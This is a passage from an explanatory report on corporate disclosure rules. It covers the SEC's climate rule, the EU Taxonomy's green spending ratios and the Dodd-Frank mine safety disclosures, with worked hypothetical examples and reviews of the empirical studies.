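A hypothetical boatbuilder has pretax profit of $40 million and shareholders' equity of $600 million, so its thresholds are $400,000 for the income statement and $6 million for the balance sheet. A hurricane floods its factory and destroys some of the machinery.

| | Income statement ($ million) | Balance sheet ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup and repairs | 0.6 | – |
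| Machinery destroyed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Replacement machinery | – | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **2.6** | **5.0** |
| Threshold | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Disclose? | Yes | No |

The destroyed machinery counts in both columns because its loss reduces profit and removes an asset from the balance sheet. The rule adds the amounts for the old and new machinery together. If the amounts offset each other, the balance sheet total would be only $1 million.

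The boatbuilder would have disclosed the $2.6 million but not the $3 million it spent on new machinery. The SEC accepted that a company might cross only one of the two thresholds, and noted that such a company could disclose both totals voluntarily. In the memorandum *SEC's Final Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, Grannis, Lopez and colleagues (2024), lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, doubted that many companies would do so.

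If insurance pays the boatbuilder $2.2 million, the storm reduces its profit by only $0.4 million, apart from lost sales. The rule would still have required the company to disclose the full $2.6 million, with the insurance money stated separately. The lawyers objected that investors care most about the net cost, which readers could have calculated themselves, as they could with the cost offsets in the PACE survey. The note would also have left out lost sales, which is a bigger gap. If the factory closes for three weeks and the company loses $7 million of orders, that could matter more to investors than the repairs, but it would appear elsewhere in the filing, if at all.

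The income threshold also changes with events unrelated to the weather. Suppose the boatbuilder settles a lawsuit the next year and its pretax profit falls to $5 million. One percent of that is $50,000, so the $100,000 minimum applies. The company would have to include a $150,000 storm cost in the note, although in a normal year it could leave out anything under $400,000. Timing matters too, because a December storm that costs $600,000, with half recorded in each of two normal years, would fall below the threshold in both.

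Grannis and colleagues called pretax income a curious choice of denominator. In 2020 the SEC had added revenue to a different disclosure test because net income alone gave odd results for companies close to breaking even.

### Which costs belong to a storm?

If severe weather or another natural condition was a "significant contributing factor" in a cost, the rule required the company to report the whole cost. In the SEC's example, if a tornado damaged a factory roof, the company would report the full repair bill even if other factors had contributed to the roof's condition.

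Unlike the incremental rule in PACE, this approach doesn't require companies to estimate what they would otherwise have spent, but it can overstate the effect of a storm. If the boatbuilder had planned to replace its machinery the following year anyway, the full $3 million would still count toward the threshold. Much also depends on the word "significant", because when a storm destroys a badly maintained roof, the company reports either the entire bill or nothing.

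Damage to a company's own property is easier to report than losses caused by a supplier's disruption. Grannis and colleagues describe a company that pays double for parts because its usual supplier fails to deliver. The company would probably have to ask the supplier whether weather was a significant factor. If so, it would report the full price of the substitute parts, even if the supplier had refunded the original order.

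The SEC also left "severe" undefined. It gave examples, such as hurricanes, drought and sea level rise, and let each company judge severity by its location, its past experience and the event's financial effect. The rule did not require companies to decide whether climate change had caused an event, and a footnote in the SEC's release suggested that even earthquakes could count. This spared accountants a scientific question they could not answer, but the totals would not have measured the cost of climate change.

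The lawyers expected auditors to find both judgments hard to review, and advised companies to agree on policies with their auditors before a storm. They also expected companies to reach different conclusions about similar events. The SEC had acknowledged this problem but accepted it rather than adopt a more rigid definition.

### What the SEC removed from the note

The SEC's 2022 proposal would have put much more into the audited statements. Companies would have reported, line by line, how severe weather and "transition activities" had affected their finances. Transition activities are steps a company takes to adapt to a lower-emission economy, such as replacing diesel trucks with electric ones. Companies would also have reported their spending on those activities and on reducing their climate risks, and calculated the figures for earlier years too.

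Many commenters said the proposed footnote would be difficult and expensive to prepare. The SEC dropped the requirement to report effects on each line of the financial statements and limited the weather disclosure to costs and losses. It also required figures for earlier years only if the company had already had to report them. In *Statement by Commissioner Crenshaw on Final Rules Regarding Mandatory Climate Risk Disclosures*, Crenshaw regretted that the final rule left transition spending out of the financial statements. She voted for the rule but called it "the bare minimum".

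The rule still covered transition spending. According to the SEC's fact sheet *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures* (2024), companies would have described material expenditures that resulted directly from reducing or adapting to a climate risk, or from pursuing a climate target. This requirement was in Regulation S-K, so no auditor would have given an opinion on the figures. It had no percentage threshold, and management would have decided what was material. The largest companies would have started in fiscal years beginning in 2026, a year later than for the note.

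Joint costs probably explain much of this division. A hurricane has a date and leaves damage that an auditor can match to invoices. If the boatbuilder buys electric trucks, it gets vehicles it needs anyway, so someone has to decide how much of the price was for the transition. The SEC kept the audit requirement for weather damage and offsets, and left the spending that most resembles safety spending to management's judgment.

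The SEC kept the 1% threshold, although many commenters wanted companies to disclose weather costs only if they were material, or at least wanted a threshold of 5% or 10%. The SEC replied that a fixed 1% would be clearer for companies, reduce underreporting and make the figures easier to compare. It did change the denominators, which had been total expenses and total capitalized costs in the proposal, and added the $100,000 and $500,000 minimums. One percent is still well below the usual 5% starting point for materiality, so the note would sometimes have included costs that few investors would consider important.

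### What the SEC expected it to cost

In 2024 the SEC estimated that the whole rule would cost a company from less than $197,000 to more than $739,000 a year, averaged over the first ten years. The first year would cost larger companies just over $1.0 million and other companies $862,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Climate Change Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*.

The note was the most expensive requirement. In its 2026 proposal to withdraw the rule, the SEC adjusted the estimates for inflation to $526,850 to set up the note and $395,138 a year to maintain it, plus $24,235 a year in extra audit fees. A company could therefore have spent about $400,000 a year to report storm costs of $100,000. Much of the work would have been record-keeping. Because the thresholds apply to the year's total, a company would have had to track the cost of every small storm in case a later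 one pushed the total over the threshold.

The SEC now estimates that withdrawing the rule would save companies $4.9 billion a year, or about $720,000 for each of the 6,766 companies it counted as filing annual reports in 2025. The per-company figure is near the top of the 2024 range, so the SEC probably assumed that most companies would have faced nearly every requirement. All these figures are rough because they rest partly on surveys and on comment letters whose estimates varied widely, and companies that opposed the rule had a reason to estimate high. Dewey points out in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (2026) that the SEC put no dollar value on what investors would lose.

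### From adoption to proposed withdrawal

Opponents sued almost as soon as the SEC adopted the rule. Republican state attorneys general, companies and industry groups argued, among other things, that the SEC had exceeded its authority and violated the First Amendment. Environmental groups sued because they thought the rule required too little disclosure. A lottery sent all nine petitions to the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. On April 4, 2024, the SEC stayed the rule until the court decided the case, but said it would still defend the rule.

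After the change of administration, the SEC voted on March 27, 2025, to stop defending the rule but did not withdraw it. That July, it told the court that it had no plans to reconsider the rule and asked the judges to decide the case. A ruling against the rule would have spared the agency the work of repealing it. On September 12, the court instead put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal public process or resumed its defense. The judges said the rule's fate was the agency's responsibility.

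On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule, and it took comments until August 3. It now believes it had no authority to adopt the rule and that the rule's costs outweigh its benefits. It cites the 1% thresholds as evidence that the rule would have produced immaterial information. It also argues that the figures would have been less comparable than the SEC claimed in 2024, because companies would have relied on different assumptions.

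The rescission was still pending on August 27, according to *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives* (Duman, 2026), and the SEC does not appear to have finalized it since. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates may sue if the SEC does so. An agency that reverses a policy has to give a reasoned explanation, and Dewey thinks the proposal does not adequately address the evidence of investor demand that the SEC collected in 2024.

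### Evidence from an untested rule

The rule's drafting history is useful evidence of what the SEC, having read companies' objections, thought they could have audited. The SEC was willing to require audited figures when a cost had an identifiable trigger, such as a storm or a purchase of offsets. For spending that depended on a company's purpose, it accepted management's account instead. PACE had the same difficulty with spending on prevention.

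The rule's effects are unknown. Grannis and colleagues may well be right that companies would have disagreed about what counts as severe weather, but there are no notes to compare. It is also unclear whether auditors would have pushed companies toward common practices after a few years, whether the work would have cost $400,000 a year, or whether publishing storm losses would have led companies to spend more on preventing them.

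## Green spending ratios under the EU Taxonomy

The SEC's climate rule would have let management decide which spending on the move to a lower-emission economy was worth reporting. The European Union removed most of that discretion in 2020 when it created the EU Taxonomy, a legal list of economic activities with technical criteria for each. Large companies must report what share of their spending goes to activities that meet the criteria. A company that buys a machine has to identify which activity the machine serves and whether that activity qualifies, but doesn't have to explain why it bought the machine.

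### Eligible and aligned activities

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, keeps the list of activities in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. An activity is *eligible* if one of these acts describes it, even if it meets none of the criteria. It is *aligned* if it also contributes substantially to one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change or preventing pollution, and does no significant harm to the other five. Alignment also requires the company to respect minimum safeguards on human rights and labor.

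Cement making is on the Taxonomy's list, so every cement plant is eligible, however much carbon dioxide it emits. A plant is aligned only if its emissions per tonne are below a set limit and it passes the harm tests, such as those on water and chemicals. Many activities are not on the list, and some of them do little environmental damage, so a company with a low eligible share is not necessarily a polluter.

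### What enters each ratio

Article 8 of the Taxonomy Regulation requires companies outside the financial sector to report the Taxonomy-aligned share of their turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure. The first ratio covers sales, and the other two cover spending. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2021) sets out how to calculate them.

The denominator of the capital ratio is everything the company added to its tangible and intangible assets during the year, before depreciation. It includes assets that came with the purchase of another business. For each component, the regulation cites a paragraph of the international accounting standards, so readers can trace the total to the financial statements. The numerator is the part of that total that falls under any of these headings:

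- assets or processes of aligned activities
- a plan to expand aligned activities, or to bring eligible ones into alignment
- purchases from other companies' aligned activities, and individual measures that cut emissions, if they are in operation within 18 months

A company can count spending as green before an activity meets the criteria if it has a plan for the activity to meet them. Its management body must approve the plan, and the company must publish it. The activity must normally meet the criteria within five years, or up to ten if the company can show that the upgrade needs longer. If the plan stops meeting these conditions, the company must correct the ratios it has already published. If the Commission changes the criteria midway, the company must update the plan within two years or restate its ratio.

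The operating ratio has a much smaller denominator. It covers research and development that the company has not recorded as an asset, building renovation, short-term leases, maintenance and repair, and other direct costs of servicing equipment from day to day. It excludes raw materials, energy and production workers' wages. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Consultation Paper on Technical Advice on selected KPIs* (2026) that the denominator is narrow because the ratio was meant to complement the capital ratio by indicating how a company maintains or improves its environmental performance.

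Several rules prevent double counting. A company cannot count development costs as operating expenditure if it has already counted them as capital expenditure. If the leak-sensing valve project were aligned, the $6 million that its maker recorded as an asset in the second year would go into the capital ratio and the other $6 million into the operating ratio. An activity that serves two environmental objectives counts only once in the total. A company that has financed aligned projects with green bonds must also publish a capital ratio without that spending, so that an investor who holds both its bonds and its shares doesn't count the same project twice.

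The rules cover joint costs in much less detail. When one facility serves several activities, the company must divide the amounts among them using criteria "appropriate for the production process" and explain its method.

### A cement maker's two ratios

A hypothetical company has two cement plants, A and B, and a factory that makes ceramic tiles, which are not on the Taxonomy's list. Plant A meets the criteria for cement. Plant B doesn't, but the board has approved a four-year plan to bring it below the emissions limit with a new kiln.

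| | Amount (€ million) | Eligible | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital expenditure** | **100** | **60** | **32** |
| Equipment for Plant A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First year's work on Plant B's kiln | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Solar panels for the tile factory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other equipment for Plant B | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Tile machinery | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Operating expenditure** | **20** | **12** | **4** |
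| Maintenance of Plant A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Research on Plant A's process | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maintenance and short leases at Plant B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Maintenance of the tile factory | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Research on tiles | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The company's Taxonomy-aligned share is 32% for capital expenditure (32 ÷ 100) and 20% for operating expenditure (4 ÷ 20). The eligible share is 60% for both.

If the company abandons the kiln plan in the third year, it must restate the first year's capital ratio as 12% instead of 32%. If it had also bought a tile business with €100 million of equipment in the first year, the original ratio would have been 16%, with the same green spending.

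The full €20 million for the kiln counts, although a standard kiln might have cost €16 million. Under the incremental rule in the PACE survey, the company would have reported only the €4 million difference. Everything the company buys for Plant A also counts, including a replacement forklift truck. The 32% is therefore the share of investment that went to qualifying activities, not the share spent on protecting the environment.

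The operating ratio leaves out most of the company's running costs. If running costs total €400 million a year, the ratio covers 5% of them. The ratio would not change if Plant A switched to a cleaner fuel that cost €30 million more a year.

### What companies have reported

Companies began publishing eligible shares in 2022 and aligned shares in 2023. The Commission's factsheet *The EU Taxonomy's uptake on the ground* (2024) counted €191 billion of aligned capital investment in the reports of about 600 companies in 2023, and €249 billion in the reports published by early May 2024. The Platform on Sustainable Finance (2025), which advises the Commission, sampled 2,180 listed companies. It found €250 billion for 2023, up 34% in a year, according to Rinnovabili. Financial services commissioner Maria Luís Albuquerque gave a figure of €273 billion for 2024, which Eunews (2025) reported as evidence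 that companies like the system.

Linklaters' *Stocktake of the EU Taxonomy in action* reports that around 20% of companies' capital investment was aligned with the Taxonomy in the Commission's 2024 figures, and more than 60% among electricity providers. Few companies are close to the average. ISS-Corporate's *What the EU Taxonomy Is Revealing About Corporate Transition Readiness* examined almost 1,700 non-financial European companies and found that just over half reported zero aligned turnover and zero aligned capital expenditure.

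For the operating ratio, ESMA published averages over four years:

| Financial year | Companies reporting an eligible share | Average eligible share | Average aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 960 | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 1,466 | 25.7% | 10.0% |
| 2023 | 1,649 | 29.7% | 9.9% |
| 2024 | 1,737 | 31.1% | 10.1% |

The aligned figure for 2021 is less reliable because reporting was voluntary and only 492 companies disclosed it. Since then the average has stayed at about 10%. Total aligned operating expenditure still rose, to €92 billion in 2024, but ESMA attributes the increase to more companies reporting, not to greener spending at each one. Electricity and gas suppliers and carmakers accounted for almost 60% of it.

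The growth in aligned capital investment needs the same caution. More companies have reported each year, and the Commission has added activities to the list, so the total would have grown even if no company had changed its plans. Economists compared eligible with non-eligible firms across the EU before and after 2019 and found that the Taxonomy by itself had not raised corporate investment. But their comparison mostly tests the effect of announcing the list, because few companies had published an aligned ratio in the period they studied. It is still unclear whether publishing the ratios changes investment.

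### Why investors ignore the operating ratio

Investors told ESMA that they do not rely on the operating ratio, and companies said that it takes a lot of work for little or no benefit. Across companies, aligned operating expenditure has a correlation of 81% with aligned capital expenditure and 90% with aligned turnover, so a reader who has those two figures learns little from the third. Only three companies in ESMA's sample reported the operating ratio alone.

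The amounts are also small. ESMA compared the ratios with the 2024 accounts of 388 companies that had some aligned operating expenditure. At the median company, the ratio's denominator was about 5% of operating costs and the aligned part about 1%. These are probably overestimates for companies in general, because ESMA left out those with no aligned operating expenditure.

Much of the reporting work arises because ordinary accounts rarely show maintenance, repairs or short-term rent on separate lines. In the digital tags that listed companies attach to their accounts, the expense categories closest to the Taxonomy's definition made up only 7% of operating cost tags. A large group therefore has to extract the figures from broader totals, then assign each amount to an activity, site by site. Companies also disagree about what the "other direct costs" of servicing equipment include, which makes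 their denominators hard to compare. ESMA's consultation asked companies how much this work costs them.

Most of the people ESMA consulted informally wanted to abolish the ratio. ESMA could not propose that, because the requirement is in the Taxonomy Regulation and the Commission had asked only about the detailed rules beneath it. ESMA's preferred option in July 2026 was to limit the ratio to research and development, with a voluntary second ratio for costs such as green purchasing. The cement maker would then report 25%, because €1 million of its €4 million in research spending is aligned.

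Accountancy Europe's *EU Taxonomy Disclosures Delegated Act* (2026) supported the narrower ratio as a way to reduce the burden. BETTER FINANCE, which represents individual investors, objected that the ratio may reveal little in industries such as infrastructure, where environmental performance depends on how companies run and maintain their assets. The objection seems right for the cement maker, whose maintenance of Plant A would no longer count in the ratio. BETTER FINANCE proposed including a few clearly defined operating costs for particular industries, but this would bring back some of the sorting that companies complain about.

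### The simplification of 2025 and 2026

The Commission had already relaxed the rules by then. It adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026) on July 4, 2025, and published it on January 8, 2026, with effect from the start of that year. Companies could still use the old rules for their reports on 2025.

The main change is that a company no longer has to assess activities that together account for less than 10% of a ratio's denominator. It must report the amount separately as non-material, name the industries involved and keep the amount in the denominator. The Commission wanted to prevent companies from raising their ratios by dropping unassessed activities from the total, or from using the exemption to hide harmful activities.

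A company can also skip the operating expenditure ratio if that expenditure is not material to its business model. It then reports only the denominator and explains its reasoning. The Commission justified this by saying that operating expenditure figures are generally less useful than those on turnover and capital expenditure. The Commission also shortened the reporting templates and removed part of a harm test on chemicals. That part had required companies to check all their products for a very large number of substances, including some that suppliers were not legally required to tell them about.

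The threshold gave companies a new way to report selectively, which the European Commission tried to prevent in its *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026). The notice gives the example of a builder that does the same kind of construction in six countries. Construction makes up 40% of its turnover, and the work in one country, worth 6.7% of turnover, fails the criteria. If the builder could leave out that country as non-material, it would report 100% of its eligible construction as aligned, when the true figure is 83.3%. The notice therefore requires a company to assess the whole of an activity or none of it.

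An energy company that earns 4% of its turnover from solar power and 5% from wind can still choose not to assess either, unless it treats renewable energy as a separate segment in its accounts. The notice also doesn't prescribe a method for deciding whether operating expenditure is material, so two similar companies could reach different conclusions.

A separate change to EU company law, known as Omnibus I, limits mandatory sustainability reporting, including the Taxonomy ratios, to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million of turnover. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2025. The earlier law would eventually have reached many companies with 250 employees. If the cement maker has a turnover of €430 million, it will no longer have to report, regardless of its emissions.

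The delegated act passed despite calls to reject it, according to European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes Delegated Act simplifying Taxonomy Regulation as part of Omnibus I*. The Commission is still revising the system. ESMA delivered its final advice, *Final Report on Technical Advice on selected KPIs* (2026), on October 29. The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted simpler technical criteria on November 26, which now go to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission aims to finish reviewing the disclosure rules by early 2027 and have new ones in force between July and September of that year, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Taxonomy Disclosures Delegated Act*.

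### Strengths and limits of an official list

An official list removes decisions that PACE left to each plant. The glass plant's cleaner furnace would count in full or not at all, regardless of the price of gas. Because the criteria are public and many are numerical, outsiders can also dispute a company's answer, which is hard to do under Item 101.

The capital spending ratio has worked better than the operating spending ratio, largely because its denominator already existed in company accounts. The EU had to invent a denominator for the operating spending ratio, and companies then had to build a second set of records for a figure that few people read.

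A pass-or-fail test does not show much of the progress companies make. A cement plant that cuts its emissions by a third but remains just above the limit has an aligned share of zero, unless it has a plan to go further. A plant far below the limit gets no more credit than one that barely passes. Comparisons between industries are also misleading, since an electricity company that builds wind farms will report a much higher share than a careful cement maker.

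The list also needs continual updating. The Commission has amended the disclosure rules three times since 2021, in addition to changing the criteria. Each change to the criteria can raise or lower a company's ratio even if nothing at its plants has changed.

Counting whole activities also inflates the amounts. If industrial safety had a similar list and the hypothetical chemical plant passed the list's tests, the owner could report the full $50 million cost of the new reactor vessel as safety spending, even though the safer joints added $6 million to that cost.

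## Mine safety records in company reports

Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US law that overhauled financial regulation, requires mining companies to report how often inspectors cited each mine for violations, what penalties the government proposed, and how many miners died. It doesn't require them to report safety spending, so it doesn't need a long legal list like the one the EU Taxonomy needs for companies to report how much of their spending is green. Economists have tried to measure the law's effect on safety, and their evidence is more direct than any available on Item 101 or the Taxonomy.

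### The Upper Big Branch explosion

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet. A West Virginia senator responded by adding a disclosure requirement to the Dodd-Frank bill.

Shareholders of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, could have looked up its safety record. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, had published its inspection reports online since 2000. But no SEC rule specifically required Massey to list its citations in its own reports, and few investors were likely to search MSHA's website mine by mine.

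Section 1503 took effect on August 20, 2010. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) set out the details in Item 104 of Regulation S-K, which took effect on January 27, 2012.

### What a company lists for each mine

The law covers any company that files reports with the SEC and operates a US mine, directly or through a subsidiary. Contractors that work at a mine also count as operators. *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out what each quarterly and annual report must contain. Companies must report the figures for each mine separately rather than as a combined total, and they usually do so in a table attached as Exhibit 95.

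A hypothetical company with a coal mine and a quarry might report this for one quarter:

| Item | What it means | Coal mine | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant and substantial" citations | Violations that could contribute significantly to a hazard | 21 | 2 |
| Section 104(b) orders | The company did not fix a cited violation in time | 1 | 0 |
| Unwarrantable failures | Violations that involve more than ordinary negligence | 2 | 0 |
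| Flagrant violations | Reckless or repeated failure to fix a known and dangerous violation | 0 | 0 |
| Imminent danger orders | An inspector ordered miners out of a dangerous area | 1 | 0 |
| Proposed penalties | The total, including any that the company contests | $64,000 | $1,500 |
| Deaths | Mining-related deaths | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern of violations | Whether MSHA has given notice of one | No | No |
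| Legal actions | Cases pending before the federal mine safety commission | 5 | 0 |

The company must also sort the pending cases by type and say how many began and ended during the quarter.

Almost everything in the table is a conduct metric, and deaths are an outcome metric. The only dollar figure is the proposed penalties, which do not measure what the company spent on roof supports or ventilation. Before 2010, according to Crowell & Moring, SEC staff commonly asked mining companies for more detail on their safety programs and the related capital expenditure. Congress did not turn those questions into a requirement, so a company discusses its safety costs only when they are material.

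A company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order or a written notice that a mine has a pattern of violations. The filing must give the date, the type of order or notice, and the mine's name and location. Congress also required a filing for warnings of a *potential* pattern, but MSHA later stopped issuing them. Foreign companies that don't use Form 8-K are exempt from the four-day rule but still report their totals.

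No materiality threshold applies to these disclosures, so a company must report even a single citation, and anyone can compare the reported number with MSHA's records. Crowell & Moring's lawyers read the SEC's correspondence with mining companies from January 2010 onward and found few complaints about the new tables. In one case, SEC staff noticed that a penalty in a company's exhibit was lower than the figure on MSHA's website. The company explained that MSHA had assessed the penalty in two parts, in different years.

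### Publishing the same records twice

Because MSHA already published the records, economists could study the effect of repeating them in reports to investors. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC to mines whose owners did not. MSHA inspected both groups and published their records, but only the owners in the first group had to include them in financial reports.

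The comparison with mines outside the law matters because citations were falling across the industry. MSHA issued 156,802 citations and orders in 2011 and 139,770 in 2012, a drop of 11%, according to ISHN. Anyone who studied only listed companies would have credited the new law with the entire decline in their citations. Suppose inspectors wrote 10 citations per 100 hours of inspection at both groups of mines before the law, then 9 at mines outside the law and 8 at mines it covers. The economists would attribute only the difference between 9 and 8 to disclosure, a fall of 11%.

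Two summaries of the study, Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* and Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, report that citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at mines covered by the disclosure requirement relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. The sample included 151 mine owners registered with the SEC. An early draft of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated similar declines of about 10% for both.

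The injury result is more persuasive than the citation result. Companies don't have to report injuries in Exhibit 95, so a manager who cared only about how the exhibit looked would have concentrated on citations. Mines report their own injuries to MSHA, so some of the decline could still be due to underreporting, but the new law did little to encourage underreporting.

As safety improved, labor productivity fell by 0.9% relative to mines the law did not cover. For a mine that would have produced a million tons of coal in a year, that means 9,000 fewer tons for the same hours of work. This lost output is the closest thing the study has to a measure of safety spending, but companies would not list it as such in their accounts.

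The economists also looked at share prices after imminent danger orders. The median reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative when a company filed an 8-K than when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. For a company worth $2 billion, that is $28 million, or almost a quarter of the $120.5 million in penalties that MSHA assessed against the entire industry in 2012. Investors may have taken the orders as a sign of deeper trouble at the company, but such a large reaction to a routine form also suggests that the estimate is imprecise. The early draft reported a much smaller average fall of 0.39% after an 8-K, but that was the total reaction, not the difference between the two kinds of disclosure.

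### Could something else explain the improvement?

The law took effect four months after the Upper Big Branch disaster, the worst in US coal mining in decades, so other changes happened at the same time, most importantly tougher enforcement. After the disaster, MSHA began regular "impact inspections" of mines with poor records. The agency's head told Claims Journal (2014) that earlier inspections of this kind had been limited and not routine. ISHN's *MSHA* (2012) reports that MSHA credited the inspections and its program against patterns of violations for some of the improvement in compliance.

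Counting citations per inspection hour corrects for longer or more frequent inspections, but not for stricter inspectors or for owners who respond differently to the same pressure. Stricter inspectors would write more citations per hour, which would hide some of the improvement.

Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 coal mines, some of which moved between private and listed owners. When MSHA closed or moved an inspection office and a mine ended up much farther from its inspectors, violations increased at mines with listed owners but not at the others. Listed companies may also react more strongly when enforcement tightens. If so, their mines would have improved more than the comparison group after 2010 even if Congress had never passed section 1503.

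The disaster itself may have made mines safer and less productive. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a working paper on earlier accidents, found that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by between 18% and 80%, and productivity fell by 11%. Christensen and colleagues found the same pattern, but with smaller changes. The disaster's effect would bias their result if companies covered by the law owned a disproportionate share of the mines near Upper Big Branch, unless the study compared mines in the same area.

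Gilje and Wittry's main finding also makes it harder to treat the two groups as alike. After a mine passed to a listed owner, violations with a low probability of causing an accident rose by almost 57%, and coal production per hour rose by 13.2%. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average, but fatal accidents are rare, so this figure needs caution. The extra violations were concentrated at the mines where productivity had risen most, and the effects appeared only in years when coal prices were falling.

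This is consistent with Christensen and colleagues' results, which Gilje and Wittry present their work as extending. Mines with listed owners can be more dangerous than others and still have become safer after 2010. A constant difference between the two groups would cancel out of the comparison, but a difference in how they responded to the events of 2010 would not, and Gilje and Wittry's evidence on inspection offices points to such a difference.

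Disclosure probably improved safety somewhat, since repeating the records for investors was the only change specific to the covered mines. But the 11% and 13% figures are unreliable measures of its effect, because tougher enforcement may account for part of the improvement.

Even a real improvement at the covered mines could overstate the benefit to miners as a whole. Hans Christensen, one of the economists behind the study, warned in *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies subject to the law may become less willing to operate dangerous mines and leave them to owners that don't file with the SEC. The miners would then face the same hazards under an owner that reports less. Woody similarly argues that a law covering only SEC-registered companies is too narrow to make mining safe.

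The result may not carry over to other industries either, a question Glaeser and Guay (2017) raised in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, their published discussion of the study. MSHA has to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and it classifies violations in a standard way. Few other industries would have such a complete set of conduct metrics for companies to copy into their reports.

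### Why would repeating public information matter?

Christensen and colleagues' main explanation is that investors routinely read SEC filings but may not know that MSHA's database exists. Mutual fund holdings support this. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an 8-K, funds reduced their ownership more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. The effect was particularly strong among funds dedicated to socially responsible investing.

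The quarterly and annual tables in Exhibit 95 seem to attract much less attention than 8-Ks. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal mining companies, found no market reaction to the tables and mixed evidence of a reaction to fatal accidents. This is compatible with investors reacting to 8-Ks, because an 8-K reports a single alarming event within days, while Exhibit 95 may list dozens of citations that are months old. But a reaction to 8-Ks doesn't fully explain why citations fell across the covered mines, since most citations never lead to an 8-K.

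Managers' concern for their reputation could fill that gap. A chief executive has to certify the report that contains the table, and may ask about a mine with 21 serious citations before any investor does. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has observed what executives did with the figures.

Outside pressure has the least support. A master's thesis, *Does mandatory ESG disclosure play a role in NGOs' decisions* (Voh 2023), matched 1,125 covered mines with 1,125 similar ones and searched for them in campaigns by non-governmental organizations between 2010 and 2013. Covered mines did not become significantly more likely to appear in a campaign. The test is weak because it treats January 2012 as the start of disclosure, although companies had been reporting since August 2010. Much of the "before" period therefore came after the law took effect. Campaigners also had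 little reason to wait for a quarterly report when MSHA updated its website every day.

### Contested citations

Companies must report citations and orders even if MSHA later withdraws them. An article in the National Law Review argued that this probably makes their safety records look worse to investors than they are, and a version of it on Mondaq said that a substantial proportion of MSHA's enforcement actions are later reduced or vacated. The problem is worst for imminent danger orders, because a company must file an 8-K within four business days, too soon for even an expedited hearing, and must do so even if MSHA withdraws the order in the meantime.

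Companies can explain the status of a citation, and many add footnotes to their tables. If MSHA withdraws an order before the 8-K is due, the company can say so in the filing. Delaying disclosure until a final decision would create a worse incentive, since a company could keep any citation out of its reports for as long as it contested the citation.

Footnotes work well for correcting errors in the quarterly table, because investors hardly react to it, but they work less well for the 8-K. The estimate of 140 basis points is the best evidence both that the 8-K works and that errors in it do harm. If it is even roughly right, a mistaken order can cost shareholders millions of dollars before anyone corrects it.

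### Do investors need the numbers?

Other critics think the information doesn't belong in company reports at all. Burton (2016), in *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors*, groups the mining rule with conflict minerals reporting and other mandates he considers harmful to investors. Lynn, in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Specialized Corporate Disclosure*, calls such provisions an "unprecedented incursion" into company reporting to serve other policies.

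The critics have a point about the size of the penalties. MSHA assessed $120.5 million in 2012, or roughly $860 for each citation and order it issued that year, which is trivial for almost any listed company. The table is also hard to interpret, because companies don't have to say how many hours their miners worked or how long inspectors spent at each mine. In the example above, the coal mine has ten times as many serious citations as the quarry, but it might also employ twenty times as many people.

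The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, took the opposite view, arguing that the rule would make it harder for companies like Massey to hide their safety records from shareholders, according to ISHN's *Wall Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records* (2011). "Hide" is too strong, since the records were already online, but the argument is sound because, under the balancing test in *Basic v. Levinson*, a run of serious citations can be material as a warning of an explosion even if the penalties are not.

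### The 2026 proposal to move the data

In January 2026, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested updating parts of Regulation S-K, including mine safety disclosure (Morrison, 2026, *SEC's Uyeda Suggests Areas of Reg. S-K Modernization*). According to BCLP, he suggested moving the data from the quarterly 10-Q to a separate filing, such as an 8-K or Form SD, the form companies already use for conflict minerals.

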